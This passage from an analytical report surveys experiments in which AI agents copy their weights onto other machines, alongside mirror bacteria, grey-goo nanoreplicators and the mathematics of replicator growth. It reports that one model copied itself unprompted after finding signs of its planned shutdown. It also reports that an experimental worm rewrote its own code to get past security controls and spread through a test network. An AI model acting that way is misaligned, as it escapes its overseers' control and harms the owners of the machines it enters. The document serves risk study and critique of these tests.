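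The new provider could cut it off too. But any company with the right hardware can provide an open-weight model, so no single company could cut it off for good. In July 2026, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* placed the open-weight Kimi K3 just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Kimi K3 has weakened the objection, which was strongest when only a handful of companies had a good enough model.

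### Skilled models are heavy

Larger models tend to be more skilled, which helps with several steps of self-replication, from breaking into computers to earning money. But they are also harder to transfer and run. A 1.5-terabyte model takes about 100 times as long to transfer as a 14-gigabyte one, and renting hardware to run it costs 40 to 110 times as much. It is also too large to run on nearly every computer in the world.

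Size need not stop an open-weight model from replicating if there is money to pay for a server. Since Kimi K3's release, anyone with about $100 an hour and an available server can run a model close to the best commercial ones. Jeff Watkins, one of the experts Live Science interviewed in May, had said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it would need too many resources. A closed model would also have to obtain its own weights first.

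Small models are also getting better. In Air and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights produced working copies more often than a slightly older one with 122 billion. A good scaffold can make up for some of the remaining difference. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that models small enough for a single GPU already make good enough decisions to be dangerous, and mainly lack technical knowledge. Their scaffold supplies that knowledge when the model needs it. Here design intelligence substitutes for size, because people worked out in advance what the model would have to look up.

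Guan and colleagues also found a way for most copies to run on machines without a GPU. They built an experimental worm and released it in an isolated network that included ordinary office machines and small connected devices. When the worm took over a machine with a GPU, it installed an open-weight model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their requests to that model, much as an OpenClaw agent sends its requests to a company. The worm only occasionally had to copy the large model file, and no provider could cut it off by closing an account.

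Sharing could also make a very large model affordable. If 50 agents shared a server with eight B300s at $87 an hour, each would pay $1.74 an hour, about the price of an A100. But the worm's light copies would then depend on a much smaller number of GPU machines. Defenders who disconnected those machines would leave the light copies without a model to direct them, but they would have to find every one, because each GPU machine holds a complete model and can supply the remaining copies.

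## Which AI models have copied themselves in tests?

At least 14 AI models, all open-weight, have copied their own weights onto another machine, real or simulated, and started the copy. The smallest have about 14 billion weights, which take up roughly 30 gigabytes. Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own files, have made working copies of an open-weight model instead.

In nearly all these tests, researchers told the model to copy itself, so the results show ability but give little evidence about whether a model would copy itself without being told to. The tests also differ in how much of the work the researchers had done beforehand.

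### Copying onto a machine that is already open

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai made the widest comparison of models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 open-weight models, ranging from under 2 billion to 123 billion weights, and gave each model ten attempts.

The Fudan team set a fairly strict standard for success. The new model and its scaffold both had to be running on the target and answering requests, and the copy could not depend on the original. The team used open-weight models because a copied agent that still sent its requests to a company's model would not have met this standard.

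The target was a simulated machine that had only basic software installed and that the model could already access. The model had to log in, transfer its files, find out which programs were missing, install them, and start everything in the right order. The researchers didn't tell it how, but they gave it a general-purpose scaffold that let it type commands and prompted it at each turn to explain the situation, list what was missing and plan three steps ahead.

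Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. A model with 14 billion weights succeeded in one of ten attempts, and a model with 123 billion succeeded in seven of ten. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are wide, about 2 to 40% for the smaller model and 40 to 89% for the larger. The gap between the two is probably real, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models in between.

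General ability also mattered. Pan and colleagues saw successful copying only in models that averaged more than 39 on LiveBench, a public test covering several fields. Scores for reasoning, language and following instructions correlated most strongly with success. Size predicted success only imperfectly. Air and colleagues cite a 70% success rate in the Fudan work for Qwen2.5-32B, which is about a quarter the size of the largest model.

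These results seemed to contradict tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tried stronger models on separate parts of replication and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. Pan and colleagues point out that the companies hadn't published enough about their scaffolds for anyone to repeat the tests. But the Fudan task may have been easier. The model didn't have to rent a machine or get into one, and language models' training data contains many examples of moving files and starting programs.

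The team also tried harder conditions, including a target with too little disk space, missing tools and a restricted network. In another scenario, a model working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. The researchers observed successes in every scenario. Models can therefore copy themselves unprompted under conditions designed to bring this out, but the tests don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

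### Getting in first

In tests by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, agents lacked the Fudan models' main advantage, because they had to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine before they could copy anything to it. Each target was easy to break into, with a single flaw and no further defences. The scaffold ran every command without human approval.

The table gives the results for the first target. In the Qwen model names, the number before the B is the total number of weights in billions.

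| Model | What it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
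| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These figures exclude runs where the model refused to take part. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. If we count refusals as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's to 7%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, especially with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model to refuse less.

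Claude's success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. One expert interviewed by Live Science said this trajectory was the "genuinely new" part of the study. But the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model became 14 times as good at any particular skill.

Air and colleagues divide the task into eight steps, and a failure at any of them ruins the attempt. The steps aren't equally hard, but if they were, a model that completed each one 70% of the time would succeed in about 6% of its attempts (0.7<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.058), and a model that completed each one 97% of the time would succeed in 78%. A fairly ordinary gain in reliability can therefore take a model from rarely copying itself to usually succeeding.

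For the same reason, results from tests of individual skills call for caution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of such tests called RepliBench, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not claim that a model that passed them all could complete the whole cycle.

For the open-weight models, copying themselves was often harder than breaking into the target. We can calculate how often a model that gained full control of the target then produced a working copy.

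| Model | Gained full control of the target | Working copies among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% of runs | about 30% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | about 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | about 57% |

Qwen3.6-27B did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B entirely because of what it did after gaining access. The larger model fell behind most when it handed the copying to a second agent, which often failed to find the model's files on the machine it was already running on. A person who knew where the files were could have prevented these failures with one line of instructions.

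### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could copy itself again. They gave a copy that Qwen3.5-122B had successfully set up a new target with a different flaw. The copy succeeded in 9% of its attempts. Copies from that second generation succeeded in 6% of theirs.

If each generation had only one attempt, the chance of three successes in a row would be 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one in a thousand. The copies had identical weights, so the success rates may have fallen because each generation faced different targets. A copy also inherits whatever software its parent installed, and a careless installation could make its work harder.

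In another experiment, the chain ran without interruption. The researchers rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first server. It entered the second server, which was deliberately vulnerable, installed itself there and passed on the original instruction. The new copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy to the fourth. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

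This run is good evidence that a model small enough for one data-centre GPU can complete the cycle several times in a row. But the researchers had prepared each server, rented a suitable GPU for it, and made the next target reachable under the same name, so the run is weak evidence about how far such a chain would get by itself.

### Weak agents that keep trying

Guan and colleagues tested their experimental worm on a whole network instead of one target at a time. The isolated network had 33 simulated Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices, each with at least one deliberate vulnerability. The worm started on a single machine with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses. It ran for seven days without human help, and the team repeated the experiment 15 times.

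The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU. The model was reasonably good at identifying a target's weaknesses but much worse at exploiting them.

| Stage | Success rate | Average number of machines reached, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 82% of attempts | 31.3 |
| Entered the machine with full control | 44% of attempts | 23.1 |
| Started a copy there | 88% of the machines it had entered | 20.4 |

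An average run ended with copies on about 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was about five.

In about two-thirds of the failures to enter a machine, the model chose a sensible approach but made mistakes in its code. Roughly two in three attempts by an individual agent produced no copy. The group did better because other copies could try the same machine again, possibly with a different approach.

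If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (2/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 87%, after five attempts and 98% after ten. The same principle applies to von Neumann's three machines, where a majority vote corrects individual mistakes, except that the worm needs only one success instead of a majority.

But the worm ran for a week and still failed to copy itself to 38% of the machines, so its attempts can't have been fully independent. Every copy used the same model and had the same weaknesses. The worm did much worse on some types of target than others, and when a machine required something the model did badly, sending another copy didn't help much.

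The copies also cooperated. They shared what they learned, and each reserved a target before starting on it so that two copies didn't waste time on the same machine. If defenders cleaned one machine, a surviving copy could enter it again.

Even so, the worm spread slowly. At first the number of copies grew by roughly the same amount each day, then it levelled off as the remaining machines became harder to enter. Slammer spread far faster because it needed only one flaw that thousands of machines shared, while the AI worm had to work out a separate approach for each target.

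A further test showed that the worm could work out how to use new information, which Slammer could not do. Three deliberately vulnerable machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm received published information about these flaws while it was running, and entered the machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

Much of this performance came from the scaffold. It divided the job into stages, checked that the agent had finished each stage before starting the next, and made the agent drop an approach that kept failing. It also included ready-made tools for installing a copy. When the model had to write those steps itself, it kept making errors. With the tools, it mostly had to deal with unexpected problems, and the success rate for starting a copy reached 88%. Clark (2026), writing in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467*, also credits the result to an open-weight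 model combined with a well-designed scaffold.

In the main experiments, all the worm's copies used a language model on a shared pool of GPUs, because the team had only 30 GPUs for all its experiments. The worm therefore didn't have to install its own model. In a separate test with physical GPUs, it installed the model and started a full copy in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Guan and colleagues say the shared pool shouldn't have increased how far the worm spread, but may have made it spread faster.

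A few times, the worm rewrote its own code to get past a machine's security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself. This made its own records unreliable, so the researchers checked each machine from outside before counting a copy.

### Television boxes instead of a data centre

All the models that had completed the cycle so far needed a powerful GPU, which most machines don't have. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether cheap household devices would be enough. Their October post attracted far more public argument than the earlier studies.

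Several experiments each tested a different part of the problem. In one, a model with 9 billion weights had to get AI software running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. A conventional worm works only on the kinds of machine its author prepared it for, whereas this model worked out for itself how to get the software running.

In another experiment, the researchers connected 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Together they cost about $825 and had 60 gigabytes. The boxes ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights, which was too large for any one of them, so each handled a small part.

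The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to plan and carry out one copy, it would take about 71 hours at this speed, or less than three hours at ten tokens a second.

Zhou and Freeman likewise expect that a replicator on such devices would take days to double. With a doubling time of three days, a group of 15 boxes could grow to nearly a million in about seven weeks if it never ran out of devices it could enter and nobody interfered. They worry mainly that it would be hard to stop, because there would be no central point from which to switch it off.

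The experiment closest to self-replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The agent had to find the other machines, copy the software to them and get an AI model working on each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the task. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 38% to 96%. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

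These experiments did not produce a working replicator. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a television box. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The models running on the devices were therefore not copies of the model that put them there. This would not count as self-replication by the Fudan team's standard, which requires the new copy to be able to do everything the original could.

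Another limit, which Zhou and Freeman acknowledge, is that the devices had an open port that required no login. They treat the result as an upper bound on how well the agent would do against real devices. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

### What the critics got right

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the claim that the experiments showed self-replication. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the targets were deliberately left open. He concluded that the researchers had set the test up to succeed and that the result still did not support the headline claim.

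The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that no small model copied itself in this experiment. He is also right about the open targets, though Zhou and Freeman had said so themselves. His complaint about the instructions is weaker. Someone also had to write and release Slammer, and that didn't slow its spread. Because the instructions were explicit, the test can't show whether a model would choose to spread, but it is no worse as a test of ability.

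The disagreement is about Zhou and Freeman's forecast that, if small models keep improving at their past rate, one will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and it covers only performance in their simplified test. Outside that test, a small model that met the forecast would still have to run on slow hardware and get into devices that their owners had not left open.

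A home experiment by Saxton suggests that the smallest models are far from being able to copy themselves. He put a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory that ran part of his house, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It correctly turned "about a third" into 33, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This is a single anecdote about an older model, but an error of that kind would ruin an attempt at copying.

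Small models can make up some of this gap by learning from earlier attempts. Nolan reports that when Zhou and Freeman let them leave notes for later copies, success at setting up the software rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models' weights didn't change, so the improvement came from the notes. The notes are a working example of the initially blank memory that von Tiesenhausen wanted for his self-copying factories.

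*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat of self-replicating AI spreading as less novel than it seems.

### What success depends on

The headline success rates look similar across the four studies, but they measure different things.

| Study | What directed the copying | What the researchers made easy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Open-weight models of up to 123 billion weights | The model already had access to the target | 70% of attempts |
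| Air and colleagues | Qwen, Claude and GPT models | One known target, with a single flaw and no defences | 33% for a model copying itself, 81% for Claude copying Qwen |
| Guan and colleagues | A model on one GPU, with an elaborate scaffold | Every machine was vulnerable, and the copying tools were ready-made | Copies on 62% of the network after a week |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 on a separate server | The targets required no login | All eight devices in four of five trials |

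The clearest evidence that a better model helps comes from Palisade's Claude and GPT runs, which changed only the model and kept the scaffold, the target and the files to copy the same. The newer of Qwen's two 35-billion-weight models also did better, succeeding in 13% of runs while the older one never succeeded. But we can't be sure that general ability explains the improvement, because AI companies have also trained their newer models heavily on long programming jobs at the command line, and copying a model is largely that kind of job.

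Size matters less than the Fudan results suggest, since Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-122B, a model more than four times as large. But Qwen3.6-27B uses all 27 billion of its weights for each token, while Qwen3.5-122B uses only about 10 billion and the 35-billion-weight Qwen models only about 3 billion. Qwen3.6-27B was therefore the smallest of these models but did the most calculation per token. It was also newer than Qwen3.5-122B and ran in a different scaffold, so its lead may have had several causes.

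A good scaffold can change which part of the task is hard. Palisade's Qwen models broke into their targets fairly often but then struggled to install themselves. The Toronto-led team's worm got into machines less than half the time, but once in, it nearly always started a copy, because people had already written the installation tools. Installing software is predictable, so design intelligence can replace operating intelligence there fairly easily. It is harder to prepare in advance for breaking into a machine that nobody has seen.

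The ease of the targets probably affected the results more than any other factor, and it is the one we learn least about from these studies. Nobody was defending the targets. Guan and colleagues say that a real network would mix a few vulnerable machines with many well-protected ones. If only one machine in 50 were vulnerable, and their worm spent the same effort on each, it would produce a copy about once in 150 attempts instead of once in three. A more capable model might recognize the hopeless targets sooner, or find a way into some of them.

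## When does a replicator become dangerous?

How dangerous a replicator is depends on how fast it copies itself, how long the copies survive, and how much harm each copy does. The tests of AI models measured speed but not survival, because nobody tried to remove the copies.

The number of copies alone doesn't determine how dangerous a replicator is. Freitas and Merkle mention a probiotic capsule, which people swallow for their health, that contains at least 2.9 billion live bacteria. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers does serious harm even if it never copies itself.

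### Copying against removal

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies each copy makes before something removes it. If each copy makes *b* new copies a day, and a fraction *d* of all copies disappears each day, then

R = *b* / *d*

A population grows only if R is above 1. Its doubling time is then ln 2 / (*b* − *d*), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

Suppose a replicator makes one copy every three days, so *b* is 1/3. If copies last ten days on average, *d* is 1/10 and R is about 3.3. The population then doubles every 0.693 / (0.333 − 0.1) days, or about every three days. If the same replicator's copies are removed faster and last only two days on average, *d* is 1/2 and R is about 0.67. The population then halves roughly every four days, and a single copy leaves an average of two descendants before its line ends.

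R determines whether a population grows, and the doubling time determines how long people have to react. A factory that copies itself once a year and lasts 3.3 years also has an R of 3.3, but it takes about a year to double. A program that copies itself every hour but lasts half an hour has an R of 0.5, so its population dies out even though it copies 72 times as fast as the three-day replicator.

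Because R is an average, a line can also die out through bad luck. If every copy faces the same risk of removal each day, whatever its age, a line that starts from one copy dies out with probability 1/R. That is 30% when R is 3.3 and 91% when R is 1.1. But even with an R of 1.1, 25 separate releases have about a 91% chance of starting at least one lasting population.

Growth eventually stops when hosts or materials run short. Suppose there are a million suitable hosts, and a copy fails whenever it lands on one that is already taken. Growth then stops once a share of 1 − 1/R is taken. With an R of 3.3, that is 70%, or 700,000 hosts, and reaching it takes at least eight weeks. If defenders cut the average lifetime from ten days to four, R falls to 1.33 and the limit falls to 250,000 hosts. Faster removal therefore helps even when R stays above 1. It has to start early enough, though, and Slammer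 had infected nearly every host it could before anyone blocked it.

### Bacteria with few natural enemies

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" nucleotides and its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms throughout. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that mirror bacteria should not be created. Its 38 authors included Craig Venter, whose laboratory made the minimal cell, and researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria.

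A mirror bacterium would probably copy itself slowly, because it couldn't digest most natural sugars and amino acids. Like many ordinary bacteria, though, it could grow on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol and ammonium.

But a mirror bacterium would also die much less often. *Microbial Primer* (Cooper and Sweere, 2026) describes viruses called phages as the most common cause of bacterial death. Phages couldn't reproduce in a mirror bacterium because its machinery couldn't read their genes. Single-celled predators would struggle to digest it, and most of the receptors that alert an animal's immune system wouldn't recognize it.

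Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and die at the same rate, so their R is 1. Mirror bacteria that divide a third as often but avoid 80% of the deaths have an R of (1/3) / 0.2, or about 1.7. These numbers are invented, but they show how a slow replicator could spread where a faster one only holds steady.

Cooper and Sweere think mirror bacteria could injure an animal simply by multiplying until there were too many of them, without toxins or any special equipment for invading the body. Bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. Cooper and Sweere compare the danger to inherited disorders that disable one part of the human immune system. Two of these disorders kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror bacteria would probably evade more of the immune system than either disorder disables.

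The immune system would have some defense against mirror microbes. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that the anthrax bacterium's outer capsule contains a mirror-form amino acid, and that a vaccine based on it produced antibodies. But the body probably couldn't cut mirror proteins into the fragments it needs for a full immune response.

The main scientific dispute is whether R would be above 1 in the wild. Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled the spread of mirror organisms and concluded that poor access to nutrients and competition from existing life made widespread establishment highly unlikely (*Ecological constraints to mirror life*, 2026).

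In *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) replied that many of these models assume mirror bacteria die as often as natural ones. That assumption removes the mirror bacteria's main advantage. When the models include predators that eat only natural bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. Pla-Mauri and colleagues had treated this as a special case, mostly limited to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predation, but according to Agashe and colleagues, phages, predators and immune systems are often the main causes of bacterial death in healthy soils, surface waters and living hosts.

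The reply is convincing about the models, since their results depend heavily on the assumed causes of death. It isn't independent of the original warning, because five of its six authors also signed that warning. No one can directly measure R for an organism that doesn't exist, and R would probably be above 1 in some places and below 1 in others.

A mirror bacterium would replicate without any intelligence, but making one would take an enormous amount. Adamala and colleagues expected it to be harder than anything biological engineers had done, and at least a decade away. Evolution couldn't produce a mirror bacterium from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all of a cell's molecules would have to be reversed together.

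Human intelligence might not be enough to stop mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere expect some existing antibiotics to kill the bacteria, so doctors might be able to treat individual patients. But nobody could keep the world's soils and oceans supplied with antibiotics.

### Machines that eat the living world

In the "grey goo" scenario, microscopic machines turn all living things into copies of themselves. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen. His simplest machine has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. With nothing to slow it down, it would convert all the carbon in living things in about two hours. He then considered what would limit that speed.

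- *Travel.* Machines that drift on the wind would take about a month to cover the Earth from one release point. An attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced points could cut this to six hours.
- *Materials.* Existing designs contain 4 to 8% sulphur by weight, while the human body contains about 0.2%. Gathering enough sulphur could make copying 19 to 41 times slower.
- *Heat.* Building the machines would release so much heat that fast copying would burn or boil their food supply. If they warmed the Earth by only about 4°C, converting all living matter would take around 20 months.
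- *Light.* Solar-powered machines in the air would eventually shade one another. Once they blocked the whole sky, their growth would no longer be exponential.

Heat limits the machines' growth early. In one of Freitas's examples, they reach that limit after converting only 0.001% of living matter. From then on, each doubling has to take about twice as long as the one before.

But a limit on growth helps only if it takes effect before the replicators do serious harm. The airborne machines stop growing exponentially only once they have darkened the sky, which is already a disaster. Starting from a single machine, they reach that point in about two days. They go from blocking 1% of sunlight, which instruments could detect in 2000, to blocking all of it in only about three and a half hours. Freitas thought that sensitive dust monitors could give much earlier warning.

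He also worked out how many defensive machines it would take to hold a population steady, with R equal to 1. The defenders' total mass divided by the replicators' total mass must equal the time a defender takes to destroy one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If destruction takes 10 seconds and copying takes 100, the defenders need only a tenth of the replicators' mass. The defenders don't have to replicate, but someone has to build them and put them in place beforehand.

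An attacker might not want continuous growth. In Freitas's most difficult scenario, the machines copy themselves quietly until there are enough of them, then stop copying and only destroy. R is therefore zero when the danger is greatest, and defenders who monitored only growth might relax when they saw it stop.

Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk would come from fairly simple machines that fed on one uniform, energy-rich material and spread along with it. His example was tyre rubber and road asphalt. A machine that could digest every kind of living matter would be much more complex, and he considered it very unlikely to arise by accident.

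The calculations are rough and rest on designs for machines that nobody has built, but they show that even an extremely fast replicator would run into physical limits.

### Is self-replication the wrong thing to watch?

Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that a machine's ability to copy itself reveals almost nothing about how dangerous it is. It compares two imaginary nanofactories, desktop machines that make products with atomic precision. One makes tiny standard blocks from acetylene gas and assembles them into products. The other only assembles ready-made blocks, which are supplied in cassettes.

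The block assembler does perhaps a tenth of the gas-fed factory's work, so it would be much easier to design one made entirely of blocks, which could then copy itself. The gas-fed factory couldn't copy itself without perhaps 100 times as much machinery. But both make the same range of products, and the gas-fed factory can even make block assemblers. Foresight asks which would help a hostile government more in developing its own advanced nanotechnology, and the answer is the gas-fed factory, even though it can't copy itself.

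This is a good argument about misuse and about how the word "self-replicating" can mislead. The block assembler resembles the robots in a row that needed only a fuse. If the supplier stops sending cassettes, *b* falls to zero, however easily the machine can copy itself.

The argument doesn't work for a replicator that can find everything it needs outdoors. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules. A policy brief from United Nations University rates the risks from these molecules as low and the risks from self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, and WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A mirror bacterium would contain much the same molecules as those made in the laboratory, so most of the added danger comes from replication.

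A better criterion for danger is whether a machine can copy itself using only what it finds in an uncontrolled environment. Safety guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped draft for the Foresight Institute say that no artificial replicator should be able to do this.

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler similarly argued in 2004 that nanotechnology doesn't need free-living replicators, because fixed factories could make the products and wouldn't need to move around or feed on natural materials. Their argument is notable because Drexler had done more than anyone to publicize the grey goo scenario. Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical robots, which a factory could make and a doctor could inject. The robots would be simpler and work better if they didn't have to copy themselves.

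Even if a replicator can be designed safely, someone could still choose a dangerous design. Freitas and Merkle accept this, and want governments to ban replicators that aren't inherently safe. Mirror bacteria present the same problem. Scientists could make them dependent on an artificial nutrient, but Adamala and colleagues warn that once such a bacterium existed, removing the safeguard would be comparatively easy.

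Some writers on AI risk object instead that runaway machines would threaten humanity's survival only if they could change their behaviour, because people would otherwise learn how to destroy them. On this view, grey goo is a problem of AI safety. Critics reply that an airborne mould that used up the atmosphere's carbon dioxide could freeze the planet without making any decisions. The objectors accept that simple replicators could cause catastrophes, but doubt that any could wipe out a society that was defending itself.

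In terms of R, the objection is that defenders keep improving, so *d* rises until R drops below 1, and a replicator that can't adapt never recovers. That is plausible if defenders have enough time and can reach every copy. But Freitas's airborne machines might not leave enough time, and mirror bacteria could spread to places that nobody can treat. Being unable to adapt is a serious weakness, but it doesn't guarantee that people will stop the replicator in time.

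### Could a simple replicator evolve intelligence?

A replicator could evolve new behaviour without any reasoning. In one thought experiment, a machine is programmed to move one kilometre west, build a copy and repeat. A cosmic ray deletes the "k" in "km", so its descendants build a copy every metre. The altered version would soon outnumber the original if travelling took up most of the machine's time, but the change would make little difference if most of the time went on building, as in the lunar factory.

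Mirror bacteria would probably evolve too. Cooper and Sweere expect natural selection to widen their diet, and note that researchers have already evolved ordinary *E. coli* to feed on mirror-form amino acids. Each new food would raise *b*. Natural predators would face little selection pressure to adapt until mirror bacteria were already common.

Evolving intelligence is much harder, because selection favours whatever leaves more copies, and a brain takes materials and energy that could go into copying. Freitas puts the number of bacteria on Earth at about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. The fastest divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and at 20 minutes they go through about 26,000 generations a year. After billions of years, bacteria still have no brains, although one branch of life eventually evolved them. A factory that copies itself once a year would need about 26,000 years to match one year of those bacterial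 generations, and selection would have far fewer variants to act on.

A population of simple factories is unlikely to become intelligent on any timescale that matters to its builders. It could develop dangerous behavior much sooner, for example if a factory loses the instruction to stop copying itself.

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose several safeguards for a self-copying lunar factory. The main protection against evolution is error correction. The simplest version stores every instruction three times and takes a majority vote, like von Neumann's three machines. More efficient codes add check bits. A Hamming code, for instance, adds three to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven.

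How much this helps depends on the length of the instructions. Freitas and Zachary estimated that the seed would need 272 gigabits of memory. If the instructions fill that memory, an error rate of one in 10<sup>9</sup> bits, which Ellery and Eiben call routine for spacecraft, leaves about 272 errors in every copy. At the rate Ellery and Eiben would prefer, one in 10<sup>15</sup>, only about one copy in 3,700 contains an error.

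But Ellery and Eiben's factories each build two copies per generation for 13 generations, which gives about 1.6 million factories. Even at the better error rate, around 430 of them would start out with a new error. Most errors would do nothing or break something, but a few might help the factory spread.

Designers could also make every error fatal. The Foresight guidelines recommend encrypting the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles the whole blueprint. Ellery and Eiben cite experiments in Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves and compete. In those experiments, some programs could replicate but not evolve, because every possible mutation stopped them from copying.

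Even a perfect blueprint doesn't stop inaccuracies in the machine tools from building up over the generations.

Ellery and Eiben therefore add other safeguards:

- A counter limits the number of generations, much as the ends of chromosomes limit how often many human cells can divide.
- The control circuits have fixed settings and can't learn after they are built. This is awkward, because the circuits vary slightly in manufacture and need some fine-tuning.
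- People on Earth control the supply of salt, which the factories need for magnets, silicone plastics and other materials.
- A central depot on the Moon controls the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium.

The last two are vitamin parts used as brakes. If shipments stop, *b* falls to zero once stocks run out, though existing factories can keep running. The salt brake depends on the location, and Ellery and Eiben say it wouldn't work on Mars. They also considered making every factory at one central site but rejected this because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication.

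Ellery and Eiben admit that error correction may slow evolution rather than stop it. They doubt that anyone could safely steer a population that can still learn or evolve, and warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control", because it gives people false confidence.

An AI model that can copy itself already has the intelligence its developers gave it, so it doesn't need to evolve any. Exact copying of its weights leaves little variation for natural selection to act on, but an agent that rewrites its own files could change its behaviour far faster than a bacterium or a factory could.

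### What operating intelligence adds

Operating intelligence can raise *b*, lower *d*, or increase the harm each copy does. The table starts with the replicator that makes a copy every three days and lasts two days, and shows what happens if it finds twice as many usable hosts, survives twice as long, or does both.

| Change | One copy every | Average lifetime | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
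| None | 3 days | 2 days | 0.67 | Halves every 4.2 days |
| Twice as many usable hosts | 1.5 days | 2 days | 1.33 | Doubles every 4.2 days |
| Twice the lifetime | 3 days | 4 days | 1.33 | Doubles every 8.3 days |
| Both | 1.5 days | 4 days | 2.67 | Doubles every 1.7 days |

Either improvement turns a dying population into a growing one. Intelligence therefore matters most when R is already close to 1. A replicator with an R of 3.3 can spread without it, while one with an R of 0.01 would need a hundredfold improvement to keep its population from shrinking.

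A replicator that can work out how to use unfamiliar kinds of host wastes fewer attempts, which raises *b*. This ability also raises the ceiling, because more hosts become suitable.

Machines wear out and software crashes. A copy that can diagnose and repair faults lasts longer, which lowers *d*. Repair matters most for replicators that are slow or expensive to copy, such as factories.

A replicator that hides lasts longer but may copy itself less often. Suppose one with a ten-day lifetime slows from one copy every three days to one every six, and its lifetime rises to 20 days. It still makes an average of 3.3 copies in its lifetime (R), but the doubling time rises from three days to six. Defenders have more time to react but more trouble finding the copies.

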